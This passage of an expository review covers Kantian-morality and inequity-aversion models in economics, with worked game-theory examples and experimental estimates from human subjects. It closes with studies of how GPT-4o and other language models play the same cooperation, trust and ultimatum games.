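The Kantian term averages over the roles, so it also doesn't depend on how the total is divided. In Van Leeuwen and Alger's first dilemma, T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10. When one player exploits the other, the total is 100, more than the 90 from mutual cooperation. The table gives the payoffs if both players follow the same plan.

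| Shared plan | First mover | Second mover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, return cooperation | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Cooperate first, defect on a cooperator | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| Defect first, cooperate with a defector | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Defect first, defect on a defector | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The two plans in which one player exploits the other have the highest average payoff. Of these, self-interest favours the one that defects first, because few subjects returned cooperation. Van Leeuwen and Alger calculate that a player with κ = 0.2 will defect first, defect against a player who cooperates, and cooperate with one who defects. Given how the subjects played, any κ above about 0.06 is enough. This plan makes sense only as a bargain made before the players know their roles, in which each accepts an equal chance of being exploited. In that game, 10 percent of the subjects cooperated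 with a defector.

If the players move simultaneously in the same game, they have no roles on which to base such a bargain. The best shared strategy is then to cooperate at random, with probability 7/8, which yields 45.6 points on average instead of 45. Such strategies are hard to find when there are many possible actions. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any shared random strategy in a symmetric two-player game earns at least a given amount. No known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time as the number of actions grows.

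The Kantian term's indifference to distribution is clearest in the ultimatum game. In the version where the proposer offers either 50 points each or 80 for themselves and 20 for the other player, a refusal leaves both with 10. Both splits average 50, so the Kantian term gives a reason to accept either offer but no reason to prefer the equal one. Self-interest favors proposing the unequal split, which earned 71.6 points on average because 88 percent of subjects accepted it. *Homo moralis* therefore proposes the unequal split and accepts either offer. This explains neither why people offer half nor why they refuse low offers. Explaining both the dilemmas and the ultimatum game with κ requires adding something like inequity aversion.

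κ can lead to equality in one case, when each extra point is worth less to someone who already has many. An equal division then raises the average well-being of the two roles even when it leaves the total number of points unchanged. Alger and Weibull consider a rich player who can give money to a poor one, where each was equally likely to be the rich one. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth and the players have 80 and 20, a rich player with κ = 1 gives 30, which makes them equal. With κ = 0.5 the gift is about 13, and with κ at or below 0.25 it is nothing. The gift works like an insurance payment, and the calculation includes no concern for the other person. Under the same assumption about money, players with κ = 1 also split equally in Alger and Weibull's full ultimatum game.

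### Roemer's Kantian equilibrium

In *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, Roemer (2018) keeps people's preferences selfish but changes how they optimize. He replaces the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody wants to change their action alone, with a Kantian equilibrium, in which nobody wants everyone to change their action in the same way.

Roemer's standard example is a lake on which everyone may fish. Suppose five fishers each choose their hours, and one who fishes x hours earns x × (120 − total hours), because crowding lowers everyone's catch. If the other four fish 20 hours each, a fisher earns x × (40 − x), which is highest at x = 20. The Nash equilibrium is therefore 20 hours each, and everyone earns 400. If all five must fish the same number of hours, each earns x × (120 − 5x), which is highest at x = 12, where everyone earns 720.

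The Kantian outcome is not a Nash equilibrium. A fisher who expected the others to stay at 12 hours could fish for 36 hours and earn 1,296. Roemer's fishers don't consider that option, because they only compare alternatives in which everybody's hours change together.

*Homo moralis* reaches similar results by changing the preferences and keeping Nash equilibrium as the solution. Five fishers with κ = 1 also fish 12 hours each. With κ = 0.5 they fish 15 hours each and earn 675, an intermediate case that Roemer's basic concept lacks. A preference also determines what one person does among others with any κ, whereas an equilibrium concept describes a group in which everyone reasons alike. To cover mixed groups, Roemer adds "conditional Kantians", who reason in the Kantian way only if at least a fraction q of the others do. He accepts that Nash equilibrium is the rational solution in a game that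 really is played once, with no history of trust.

In *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024) prefer to put morality into the utility function, partly because this lets economists combine κ with other motives and with standard game theory. It also lets them estimate κ from choices. Roemer objects that this general strategy works easily in symmetric games, where adding a wish to maximize everyone's total payoff turns the Kantian outcome into a Nash equilibrium, but not when people differ. In that case, he says, no simple preference produces the Kantian outcome, and the economist has to know the good outcome in advance and choose preferences to fit it.

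When people differ, Roemer suggests that each person ask whether they would like everyone to increase or reduce their hours by the same percentage. He proves that in his fishing model, any outcome where everyone fishes and nobody wants such a change is efficient, meaning no one could do better without someone else doing worse.

An outcome that passes this test need not be fair. In the numerical example, every division of 60 hours among the five fishers passes. One could take 40 hours and earn 2,400, while the others take 5 hours each and earn 300, less than in the Nash equilibrium. Roemer's own model usually has only one such outcome, or at most a few, because people in it also weigh their catch against the burden of work. But the test still takes the existing proportions as given. Roemer grants that this way of reasoning is not natural, and offers it as advice that a planner might give a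 fishing community.

The efficiency also doesn't extend to outsiders. If the five fishers were instead five firms choosing how much to sell, at a price of 120 minus total output, they would each sell 12 units, the same amount as in a cartel.

### Altruism, warm glow and mistaken beliefs

Cooperation by *Homo moralis* can look exactly like altruism. Alger and Weibull show that *Homo moralis* and an altruist satisfy the same first-order condition for an equilibrium when κ equals the weight the altruist puts on the other's payoff relative to their own, a/(1 − a) in the notation used here. In the running example, the altruist's threshold for returning cooperation is a = 0.3125, a relative weight of 0.455. This is also the value of κ above which two players who can randomize always cooperate.

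The difference appears when the other player is doing something that nobody would want everyone to do. Alger and Weibull credit the economist Ariel Rubinstein with this example. Two players each choose either a first or a second action. If they choose the same action, both get nothing. If they differ, whoever chose the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. In one country, everyone always chooses the first action, so the citizens earn nothing when they play each other.

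A selfish visitor chooses the second action, which earns the visitor 1 and the citizen 2, and so does an altruistic visitor. A visitor with κ = 1 chooses the strategy that would be best if both players used it, which is to pick each action at random half the time. This visitor earns 0.5 on average and the citizen earns 1, so the citizens would rather meet the selfish visitor.

Economists also distinguish Kantian morality from warm glow, the satisfaction people take in a good act itself. In Fosgerau and Weibull's model, a consumer with κ = 0.5 buys a product that does 10 euros of environmental damage only if it is worth at least 5 euros more to them than its price. Now suppose the price includes a 10-euro tax, and the consumer knows that the government returns the revenue to the population. If everyone bought the product, these payments would make up for the damage. The consumer therefore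 no longer has a Kantian reason to abstain and buys whenever the product is worth its price, but someone who abstains for the warm glow still has the same reason to do so.

Mistaken beliefs are harder to separate from Kantian morality, because they lead to the same formula. If a selfish player thinks the other player will copy their choice x with probability κ and otherwise play y, their expected payoff is (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x), which is exactly the utility of *Homo moralis*. Psychologists use the term magical thinking for the belief that one's own choice influences someone else's independent choice. A related error, the false consensus effect, is overestimating how many other people will choose as one does.

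*Homo moralis* makes neither mistake. Fosgerau and Weibull stress that κ is part of what the player wants, not a prediction about others. A *Homo moralis* can cooperate even when certain that the other player will defect.

Choices alone can't reveal which of these is at work. Van Leeuwen and Alger therefore put each subject's stated beliefs into the first term of the utility function, and argue that any bias in those beliefs would show up there. This accounts for false consensus, but less reliably for magical thinking. A person might give a sober estimate of what others will do and still feel, when choosing, that cooperating makes the other player more likely to cooperate. Their method would then count this confused belief as morality.

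### When players face different choices

Randomizing roles lets both players use the same strategy in the laboratory, but outside it a seller can't do what a buyer does. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested how much telling people about the randomization affects their decisions. In their experiment, one subject could gain G points by making a passive partner lose L points, like a seller who knowingly sells defective goods. The experimenters always assigned the roles at random. For half of the decisions they told subjects that they had an equal chance of either role, and for the other half they told them only that they would be the one to decide.

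A subject who keeps both roles in mind takes the selfish option only if

G − κL ≥ β(G + L).

With G = 20, L = 40 and no aheadness aversion (β = 0), anyone with κ above 0.5 refuses the selfish option. If a subject with the same β thinks only about the role they have, the term κL drops out and they always take the selfish option.

Subjects chose the selfish option significantly less often when the instructions mentioned that they might have been in the other role, as the theory predicts if the reminder prompts people to universalize. The evidence is not decisive, because earlier researchers attributed similar effects to other things, such as the emotions a task arouses. If the Kantian reading is right, people gave the chance of being in the other role less weight when nobody pointed it out, even though it was equally real in both conditions. That limits how widely the theory applies, since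 a used-car dealer, for example, has no such chance and has to imagine one.

A more general solution is to define a strategy as a rule for what to do in different circumstances. Fosgerau and Weibull's consumers differ in how much they want a product, what it costs and what they know about it, but they can all follow the rule "buy if it is worth more to you than the price plus half the damage".

The difficulty is then deciding which circumstances a rule may mention, since this can change what a Kantian player does. In Rubinstein's game, two visitors with κ = 1 who choose at random earn 0.75 each on average. Alger and Weibull point out that if a coin toss first labels the players 1 and 2, both can follow the rule "choose the first action if you are player 1 and the second if you are player 2", and the average doubles to 1.5. These labels are harmless because each player is equally likely to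 get either. But a dealer could adopt the rule "sell defective cars if you are a dealer" and be content for every dealer to follow it, since dealers are seldom the victims. In a formal model the economist decides which rules are available and how likely each role is, but in ordinary life people decide this for themselves and have a personal stake in the answer.

### Does the model deserve Kant's name?

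The best-known form of Kant's categorical imperative is that people should act only on principles they could will to be universal laws. Alger and Weibull present their moral term as an application of it. The two are similar at κ = 1, where a player's choice doesn't depend on what others do or are likely to do.

Kant's standard of judgement is different, however. In his own example, a man borrows money on a promise that he knows he can't keep. Kant objects that if everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man's plan would be impossible. This objection doesn't depend on whether the man would end up poorer in such a world. *Homo moralis* judges an action by how well off it would be if everyone did the same, and by this standard it would exploit cooperators in the dilemma where T + S exceeds 2R. Exploiting them is hard to reconcile with Kant's further demand that we never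 treat other people merely as means.

Values of κ between 0 and 1 fit Kant even less well. A categorical imperative binds however large the sacrifice, while a player with κ = 0.3 cooperates only when the sacrifice is small enough. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Roemer cites, would not call even Roemer's conditional Kantians Kantian. He reserves the term for people who do their part however few others do, and calls the rest "quasi-moral".

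Van Leeuwen and Alger claim only that κ measures "a form of Kantian morality", and that modest claim is defensible. The thought experiment is Kant's, but the players judge its result by their own material payoff. A player with κ = 1 is therefore closer to a rule consequentialist, who follows whichever rule would have the best consequences if everyone followed it. Philosophers usually contrast that view with Kant's.

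## Which model fits human behaviour

Inequity aversion and Kantian morality can both lead people to return cooperation, so an experimenter who sees only the cooperation can't tell which motive produced it. To tell them apart, experimenters need games in which the two motives lead to different choices, and usually a record of what each player expected.

### Why dictator games are not enough

Van Leeuwen and Alger show that dictator games can't separate altruism from Kantian morality. Many researchers use these games to estimate social preferences because the recipient makes no choice, so the dictator's beliefs don't matter. Suppose two people are equally likely to be the dictator, and each point the dictator gives up becomes g points for the recipient. An altruist gives everything if a/(1 − a) is above 1/g. *Homo moralis* gives everything if κ is above 1/g, because an equally generous partner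 would send g points back if the roles were reversed.

Someone who gives when g = 3 but not when g = 2 could therefore be an altruist with a between 0.25 and 0.33, or a Kantian with κ between 0.33 and 0.5. More dictator games with other values of g would narrow both ranges but never rule out either motive.

Games in which both players act can distinguish Kantian morality from inequity aversion and reciprocity, because only a Kantian reacts to payoffs on branches of the game that they don't expect to reach. In the previous section's trust game (T = 90, P = 30, S = 10), a player who would give back but was sure that the other would keep everything needed a κ of at least 1/3 to invest when R was 50, but only 1/5 when R was 70. Behindness aversion raises these thresholds, to 0.55 and 0.33 when α = 0.16, but R still has an effect. If κ is zero, R has no effect on this player's decision to invest,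 whatever the values of α, β and the strength of reciprocity.

The argument works only if the experimenter knows what the player expects. In van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment, the share of subjects who invested in this game rose from 18 percent at R = 50 to 46 percent at R = 70. But subjects also became more optimistic, expecting on average that 19 percent of the others would give back at R = 50 and 31 percent at R = 70. Even at 31 percent, a selfish player would not invest, because the expected payoff is 28.6 points from investing and 30 from not investing. Some subjects were more optimistic than average, however, and could have invested for selfish reasons. The estimates therefore use each subject's own stated beliefs.

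### The average weights

Van Leeuwen and Alger base their main estimates on 112 of their 136 subjects. For a single representative agent, they estimate weights of α = 0.16, β = 0.24 and κ = 0.10. Including the 24 excluded subjects changes these only to 0.18, 0.25 and 0.11. When they estimate the weights for each person separately, the medians are 0.11, 0.18 and 0.10, but people differ widely, with κ ranging from −0.16 to 0.72.

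The estimate of each weight depends on which others are in the model. Without κ, the representative agent's α falls from 0.16 to 0.06 and β rises from 0.24 to 0.32. The ultimatum game helps explain the change in α. Anyone with α above 0.17 and no other social motive should refuse the split of 80 and 20, but most subjects accepted it, so without another social motive most people's α would have to be small. Players who would propose the unequal split themselves also have a Kantian reason to accept it, and a small κ is enough to outweigh an α of 0.18.

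Subjects with a high α also tend to have a high κ (correlation 0.43). The two weights may really be related across people, or the correlation may arise because they offset each other in the estimation.

### Two or three types of people

A single representative agent can describe everyone poorly. Van Leeuwen and Alger therefore also estimate finite mixture models, which assume that the population consists of a few types. They estimate each type's weights and its share of the population at the same time.

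| Number of types | Share of subjects | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Two | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Three | 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| | 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| | 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

In the two-type model, members of the smaller group plan to defect at every point in 84 percent of the dilemmas and to neither invest nor give back in 83 percent of the trust games. Members of the larger group plan to defect at every point in 40 percent of the dilemmas. In another 30 percent, they plan to cooperate when moving first and, when moving second, to cooperate only if the other player did. The strong cooperators in the three-type model, the 17 percent with β = 0.47, choose this conditional plan 61 percent of the time.

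Every type has a positive κ, so none is purely selfish. Van Leeuwen and Alger find this remarkable, but people who always defect in 84 percent of the dilemmas still act much as selfish people would, and a κ of 0.10 rarely changes what they do there.

κ also plays a smaller role in the individual results. For each subject, van Leeuwen and Alger looked for the combination of motives that best explained their choices, with a penalty for each extra weight. For 21 of the 112 subjects, this was self-interest alone. It included κ for only 21 subjects, β for 77, and a version of reciprocity in which kindness from the other player changes β for 45. With only 18 games per person, a weak motive is hard to detect, so these counts probably understate how common Kantian concern is. Still, the evidence that most people dislike being ahead is much stronger than the evidence that most people are slightly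 Kantian.

### How much κ improves the model

Van Leeuwen and Alger compare models using a score where lower is better. The score falls as fit improves, and rises with the number of weights and with uncertainty about which type each person belongs to.

| Motives in the model | One type | Two types | Three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| α and β | 4,969 | 4,624 | 4,606 |
| α, β and κ | 4,901 | 4,557 | 4,532 |
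| α, β and reciprocity | 4,958 | 4,542 | 4,499 |
| All of these | 4,895 | 4,482 | 4,442 |

Adding a second type improves the score by at least 340 points, far more than adding any motive does. In the two-type model, adding κ improves the score by 67 points, adding reciprocity by 82, and adding both by 143. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, 149, so κ and reciprocity explain different parts of the behaviour.

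In the two-type model with all the motives, however, the estimates for the less cooperative type are the opposite of what economists mean by reciprocity. This type is less bothered by being behind when the other player has misbehaved, and less bothered by being ahead when the other player has been kind. The better score therefore shows that people respond to the first mover's action, but it is poor evidence that they reward kindness and punish unkindness.

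Predicting choices left out of the estimation is a harder test. Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated the weights from 17 of the 18 games, predicted each subject's plan in the remaining game, and repeated this for each game. Random guessing would be right 20.8 percent of the time.

| Motives in the model | Correct with individual weights | Correct with one set of weights for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest only | 48.8% | 48.8% |
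| α and β | 55.2% | 44.0% |
| α, β and κ | 55.5% | 47.9% |
| α, β and reciprocity | 59.1% | 45.1% |
| All of these | 58.8% | 48.1% |

With individual weights, distributional preferences predict behaviour clearly better than self-interest does, but adding κ improves the prediction by only 0.3 percentage points. A representative agent, with one set of weights for everyone, summarizes the average strength of people's motives, but none of the richer models then predicts what a given person will do better than self-interest does.

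Even this test is fairly easy, because the data still include five games of the same kind as the one left out. Blanco and colleagues had less success when they measured inequity aversion in some kinds of game and used it to predict individual choices in others.

### Allowing for risk aversion

The estimates so far assume that people care only about their average number of points, not about risk. But 83 percent of the subjects made the risk-averse choice when offered a choice between lotteries, so van Leeuwen and Alger repeated the estimation with logarithmic utility, which makes a rise from 10 to 20 points worth as much as a rise from 40 to 80.

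| Representative agent | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility proportional to points | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Logarithmic utility | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.20 |

When points are valued on a logarithmic scale, the Kantian weight doubles and aheadness aversion (β) disappears. The ultimatum game again shows why. A proposer can have 50 points for certain or ask for 80 and risk ending up with 10. Subjects thought on average that 79 percent of the others would accept the unequal split, which gives asking for 80 an expected value of 65.3 points. If proposers value every point equally, those who offer half give up about 15 points, and the model can only account for this through β. On the logarithmic scale, the risky option is worth 3.95 and the safe one 3.91, so offering half involves almost no sacrifice. The Kantian term now favours the equal split too, for the reason given in the previous section.

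The logarithmic model fits better. The score improves from 4,901 to about 4,730 with one type, and from 4,532 to 4,363 with three types. The logarithmic model also makes κ more useful for prediction. With one set of weights for everyone, the version with α, β and κ is right 52.8 percent of the time, against 49.7 percent for self-interest and 48.0 percent for α and β without κ.

This is still open to doubt, because the logarithm applies to the points in a single game, as if the subjects had no other money. A few euros more or less should hardly change how much someone values the next euro. Van Leeuwen and Alger cite this argument, made by the economist Matthew Rabin, and note that other motives, such as a special dislike of losses, could produce the same choices. If so, the curve reflects a motive that the model leaves out.

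The experiment therefore leaves open whether the average person dislikes being ahead. In the logarithmic two-type model, 41 percent of subjects have a β of −0.29, which means they enjoy being ahead. κ is positive in every check, but its size varies. It is 0.27 if one assumes that subjects knew how others would behave, although that assumption fits the data worse than using their stated beliefs.

### The weights in the running example

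The dilemma with T = 90, R = 65, P = 25 and S = 10 shows how the motives can combine. Suppose the players move simultaneously, and the representative agent (α = 0.16, β = 0.24, κ = 0.10) is certain that the other player will cooperate. Cooperating gives the agent a utility of 65.

| Weights in use | Value of defecting on a cooperator | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | Defect |
| β only | 90 − 80 × 0.24 = 70.8 | Defect |
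| κ only | 90 − 65 × 0.10 = 83.5 | Defect |
| All three | 90 − 19.2 − 6.5 = 64.3 | Cooperate |

Neither aheadness aversion nor Kantian morality is strong enough alone, but together they are. (Behindness aversion plays no part here, because nobody falls behind by defecting.)

This is only an illustration, since Van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects did not play the simultaneous game. The margin is also tiny, and the agent would defect if β were 0.23 instead of 0.24, or with the logarithmic weights. Against a defector, cooperating is worth only 10 + 5.5 − 12.8 = 2.7, while defecting is worth 25. The representative agent therefore cooperates only if it thinks the other player is at least 97 percent likely to cooperate.

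In the sequential version that the subjects did play, an agent with the same weights and the subjects' average beliefs values constant defection about 3.4 points more than conditional cooperation. At λ = 7.19, this agent chooses constant defection 1.6 times as often as conditional cooperation, whereas a selfish player would choose it 2.7 times as often. The estimated social motives therefore make cooperation more common, but still less common than defection.

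### Six models of the same dilemma

*Revealed Preferences in a Sequential Prisoners' Dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2017) compares how well six utility functions fit the choices of 96 students in Zurich. In 2003, each student played one sequential prisoners' dilemma with payoffs T = 50, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 5. The students chose a plan for both roles and said how likely they thought others were to cooperate after each first move.

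As second movers, 47 percent of participants always defected, 38 percent cooperated only if the first mover had, 9 percent always cooperated, and 6 percent did the opposite of the first mover. As first movers, 56 percent cooperated.

Differences in beliefs explain why 92 percent of the conditional cooperators also cooperated as first movers, against 29 percent of the constant defectors. If everyone had correct beliefs, inequity aversion would predict the reverse, because exploitation is worse for a first mover who minds being behind than for a selfish one. But the conditional cooperators thought on average that 67 percent of the others would return cooperation, while the constant defectors thought only 35 percent would. Even a selfish player would cooperate first if they held the conditional cooperators' beliefs, and defect first if they held the constant defectors'. An experimenter who assumed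 that both groups had the same beliefs would therefore attribute to morals some of the difference in behaviour that came from beliefs.

Miettinen and colleagues then counted how many students' plans each model could explain, given their stated beliefs.

| Model | Number of weights | Students explained |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo economicus* | 0 | 28% |
| Altruism | 1 | 44% |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 60% |
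| Joint welfare, with extra weight on whoever is behind | 2 | 82% |
| The same with reciprocity | 3 | 83% |
| *Homo moralis* | 1 | 83% |

*Homo moralis* does as well as the best of the other models with a single weight. Inequity aversion does worse, partly because it can't explain the 15 students who cooperated after a defection. Fehr and Schmidt's rule that α must be at least as large as β also worsens its fit considerably. Without the rule, inequity aversion explains 79 percent.

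The percentages overstate how well all the models with weights fit, because the researchers divided the students into eight groups by the plan they had chosen and picked the weights that suited each group best. A flexible model can also explain many students' choices because it allows almost any choice. Miettinen and colleagues therefore ran eight comparisons that penalized flexibility, allowed fewer groups, or used a standard statistical fit. The two joint-welfare models were usually among the best, but *Homo moralis* or inequity aversion did better in some comparisons.

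Each student played only one game, so the data can't settle the ranking or show whether a single person combines several motives. The clearest results are that self-interest and unconditional altruism explain choices poorly, and that universalization can explain roughly as many choices as the best distributional models. The result for universalization agrees with van Leeuwen and Alger's finding that κ improves the fit, but it doesn't show that κ is the stronger motive.

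### Selling a lemon

Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe studied the Kantian motive differently. In their experiment, described in the previous section, people chose whether to gain at a passive partner's expense. The researchers varied whether the instructions first reminded people that they could have been in the other role. Each of the 453 subjects in Toulouse made 40 decisions, going through 20 sets of payoffs twice. Some instructions used neutral wording, while others described the selfish option as selling a defective good (a "lemon" in economics).

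The table gives the share of selfish choices among subjects who saw the same wording twice, with the roles mentioned only the second time.

| | Roles not mentioned | Roles mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 44% | 29% |
| Market wording | 58% | 40% |

These subjects always saw the mention of roles second, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the fall. Comparing separate groups on their first 20 decisions avoids this problem. In that comparison, mentioning roles reduced selfish choices by 18 percentage points in the market wording but by only 7 in the neutral wording, an effect of borderline significance. The evidence that the reminder reduces selfish choices is therefore firm only when people think of themselves as sellers.

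Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimate β (aheadness aversion) and κ (Kantian morality) from the repeated decisions. They find β = 0.19 and κ = 0.26 with neutral wording, and β = 0.10 and κ = 0.23 with market wording. Calling the decision a sale therefore roughly halved aheadness aversion and left κ almost unchanged. Suppose the seller can gain 10 points while the buyer loses 90. With the market weights and no mention of roles, selling is barely worthwhile, because the gain of 10 exceeds the 9.9 points of utility lost through greater inequality. If the roles are mentioned, the Kantian term subtracts another 20.5 points and the seller refuses. In the experiment, 46 percent of subjects sold at these payoffs when the instructions did not mention the roles, and 32 percent when they did.

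These values of κ are more than twice the 0.10 that van Leeuwen and Alger found with utility proportional to points. But they depend on the strong assumptions that subjects who get no reminder are completely unaware that they could have been in the other role, and that κ accounts for the whole effect of the reminder. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe argue that their estimate is therefore conservative, because it counts people who universalize without a reminder as only averse to being ahead. However, a reminder could also make people more generous by drawing their attention to the partner's loss, in which case the estimate of κ would be too high.

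The types also differ from van Leeuwen and Alger's types, which all had a similar κ. In Toulouse, a little over half the subjects had substantial aheadness aversion and a κ between 0.12 and 0.15. The rest had no clear aheadness aversion and a κ of about 0.33. If that division is right, most people are motivated mainly by either aheadness aversion or Kantian morality.

### Moral labels and moral judgements

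People may want to do what is right without working it out by universalization. Capraro and Rand (2018), in *Do the Right Thing*, had subjects choose between an equal division of money and an unequal one with a larger total, and labelled one or the other as morally right. Subjects who chose the option labelled as moral were more generous in a dictator game and more cooperative in a prisoner's dilemma, whether that option was the equal or the unequal one.

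A fixed taste for equality or efficiency can't explain this reversal, because changing the labels didn't change the payoffs. *Homo moralis* can't easily explain it either, because its Kantian term also depends only on payoffs. The experiment supports the idea that people have a general wish to do the right thing and use the wording to help decide what that is. Some of what other experiments measure as β or κ could be this wish.

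More direct evidence that people universalize comes from their moral judgements. In *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) asked people about someone who wants to use a new and more effective fishing hook. One person using it does no harm, but the fish would disappear if many did. People judged the action less acceptable when many others also wanted to use the hook than when few did, even though the others were not using it. Someone who judged the action only by its consequences would treat the two cases alike.

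This is the kind of reasoning that κ represents, and people used it without any prompting. But they gave up nothing by condemning someone else's use of a fishing hook. The study shows that universalization is part of how people think about right and wrong. In experiments with money, most estimates suggest that people will not pay very much to act on it.

### Who took part, and for how much

The experiments that estimate or rank these preferences used mostly students. In Toulouse, 81 percent of those who named their subject studied economics. The stakes were small, with average earnings of 18.80 euros in Tilburg and 15.50 in Toulouse. In a model where utility is proportional to points, higher stakes raise the cost of cooperating and the moral and social terms by the same proportion, so choices should change only by becoming less random. For κ, it is an open question whether people behave this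 way when they could lose a month's wages. Van Leeuwen and Alger call for a study with a representative sample, and they name guilt and concern for one's image as motives that their model omits.

Role uncertainty is the more serious limit. Subjects in Tilburg and Zurich didn't know which role they would have, so κ may matter less for people who know theirs, like the car dealer in the previous section. Researchers have begun to test language models on the same games, but a difference in κ between people and a model means little unless both received the same information about roles and the researchers made the same assumption about risk for both.

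## How language models behave in the same games

Lu and colleagues had the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o play the same 18 games as van Leeuwen and Alger's human subjects, under nearly the same conditions. Like the human subjects, the model made its choices without knowing its role, and it also stated its beliefs. They ran all 18 games 50 times, starting a new conversation for each game. The instructions did not specify whether the other participant was a person or a machine.

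### GPT-4o in the 18 games

The table gives the averages over the six versions of each game, from the February 2026 version of the paper.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's guess about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first in the dilemma | 30% | 97% | 53% |
| Return cooperation | 31% | 98% | 67% |
| Cooperate with a defector | 6% | 2% | 33% |
| Invest in the trust game | 44% | 97% | 59% |
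| Give back | 33% | 95% | 64% |
| Propose the equal split | 51% | 96% | 61% |
| Accept the unequal split | 91% | 92% | 63% |

GPT-4o was a far more reliable conditional cooperator than people. Lu and colleagues fitted the utility function with α, β and κ to its choices, using the method van Leeuwen and Alger had used for people.

| | α | β | κ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.77 |
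| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 7.19 |

On these estimates, GPT-4o has a strong aversion to being ahead, little aversion to being behind, and chooses much less randomly than people do. Its κ is small, though statistically different from zero. Lu and colleagues doubt that its cooperation comes from Kantian reasoning, and its behavior in the dilemma with T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10 supports their doubt. The players' total payoff in that game is larger when one exploits the other than when both cooperate, so a strongly Kantian player would not plan to cooperate in both roles. GPT-4o cooperated 94 percent of the time when it moved first and returned cooperation 90 percent of the time when it moved second.

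Lu and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o barely responds to payoffs. Across the six dilemmas, the share of people who returned cooperation ranged from 15 to 50 percent, while GPT-4o's rate stayed between 90 and 100 percent. They suggest the model may be applying a fixed rule, such as cooperating whenever possible.

However, an agent with GPT-4o's β of 0.61 would look just as unresponsive in these games. If β is the only motive, a value above 0.56 is enough to return cooperation in every dilemma, and a value above 0.5 is enough to give back in every trust game. GPT-4o's cooperation as second mover was also lowest, at 86 to 90 percent, in exactly the three games where the required β is 0.5 or higher. To tell a strong aversion to being ahead from a fixed rule, researchers would need games in which cooperation costs more.

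The ultimatum games show a clearer response to payoffs. GPT-4o accepted an 80-20 split 96 percent of the time, but an 85-15 split only 54 percent of the time. People accepted the same splits 88 and 81 percent of the time.

A third finding is that people's guesses about others roughly matched their own behaviour, while GPT-4o's did not. Lu and colleagues call this an inconsistency between belief and action. But a player can reasonably expect others to cooperate less than it does, so the test should be whether its choices make sense given its guesses and its weights, α and β. In the running example, GPT-4o guessed that 65 percent of others would return cooperation and that 33 percent would cooperate after a defection. A selfish first mover with those beliefs would narrowly prefer to defect, expecting 46.45 points from defecting and 45.75 from cooperating. With GPT-4o's α and β, cooperating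 is worth about 45 and defecting about 30, because exploiting a cooperator becomes much less attractive, so its choice to cooperate fits its guesses. The 33 percent guess is itself odd, since very few people, and almost none of GPT-4o's own runs, cooperated with a defector.

### Very cooperative or hardly at all

Lu and colleagues gave the same games to o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models trained to reason at length before they answer. Both behaved almost like *Homo economicus*. They hardly ever cooperated, accepted unequal splits, and expected little cooperation from others. OpenAI models given the same instructions therefore came out near opposite ends of the range.

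Other models show the same split. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares twelve models with the results of human experiments. In studies of the prisoner's dilemma, people typically cooperate between 20 and 50 percent of the time. In a repeated dilemma, each of the twelve models either cooperated far more often than that or did not cooperate at all.

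In the public goods game, people usually contribute substantially at first, then give less as they see others free-riding. A simulated population of conditional cooperators showed the same pattern in the benchmark's setting, with contributions falling from 48 to 7 percent of the endowment. Only one of the eleven language models with complete data showed a decline, while seven ended the game contributing more than at the start and three ended at the same level.

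The language models also did not reproduce the human response to punishment that inequity aversion was meant to explain. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the chance to punish free riders brought most people up to full contributions. The language models punished often, but contributions fell most among those that spent the most on punishment. With only eleven models, this correlation can't show whether punishment lowered contributions or low contributions led to more punishment.

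*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (October 2026) uses a game in which two players take turns. On each turn, a player can either pass or end the game by taking 75 percent of a shared resource and leaving the other player 25 percent. If nobody ever takes, the players get nothing in one version and half each in the other. At most steps, GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B took almost every time, as selfish players should according to game theory. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version that ended in an equal split. In the other version, it mostly passed until the second half of the game, when the players were closer to ending with nothing.

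The study suggests that OpenAI may have changed the behaviour of its later models by correcting for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Differences in size could also explain the change, at least for GPT-5.4-Nano. Whatever the reason, one model's results don't reliably predict how the next will behave, even when both are from the same developer.

### Dividing money when nobody can object

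Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that anyone can download on the dictator game in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper. The models were Mistral v0.3, Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, Phi 4 and its two reasoning variants, Gemma 3, OLMo 2, and Llama 4 Maverick and Scout. In their version of the game, the other player could reject the dictator's offer, but the dictator would then keep everything, so a selfish dictator should offer nothing.

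Most of the models tended to offer about half. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference to any model's offers.

Cook and colleagues fitted Fehr and Schmidt's model to the offers of every model except Gemma 3, whose offers never varied. In the notation used here, the estimates of β are 0.17 for Maverick and between 1.5 and 3.7 for the other eight models, and the estimates of α range from 1.1 to 3.3. Cook and colleagues conclude that all the fitted models except Maverick are more averse to inequality than people usually are.

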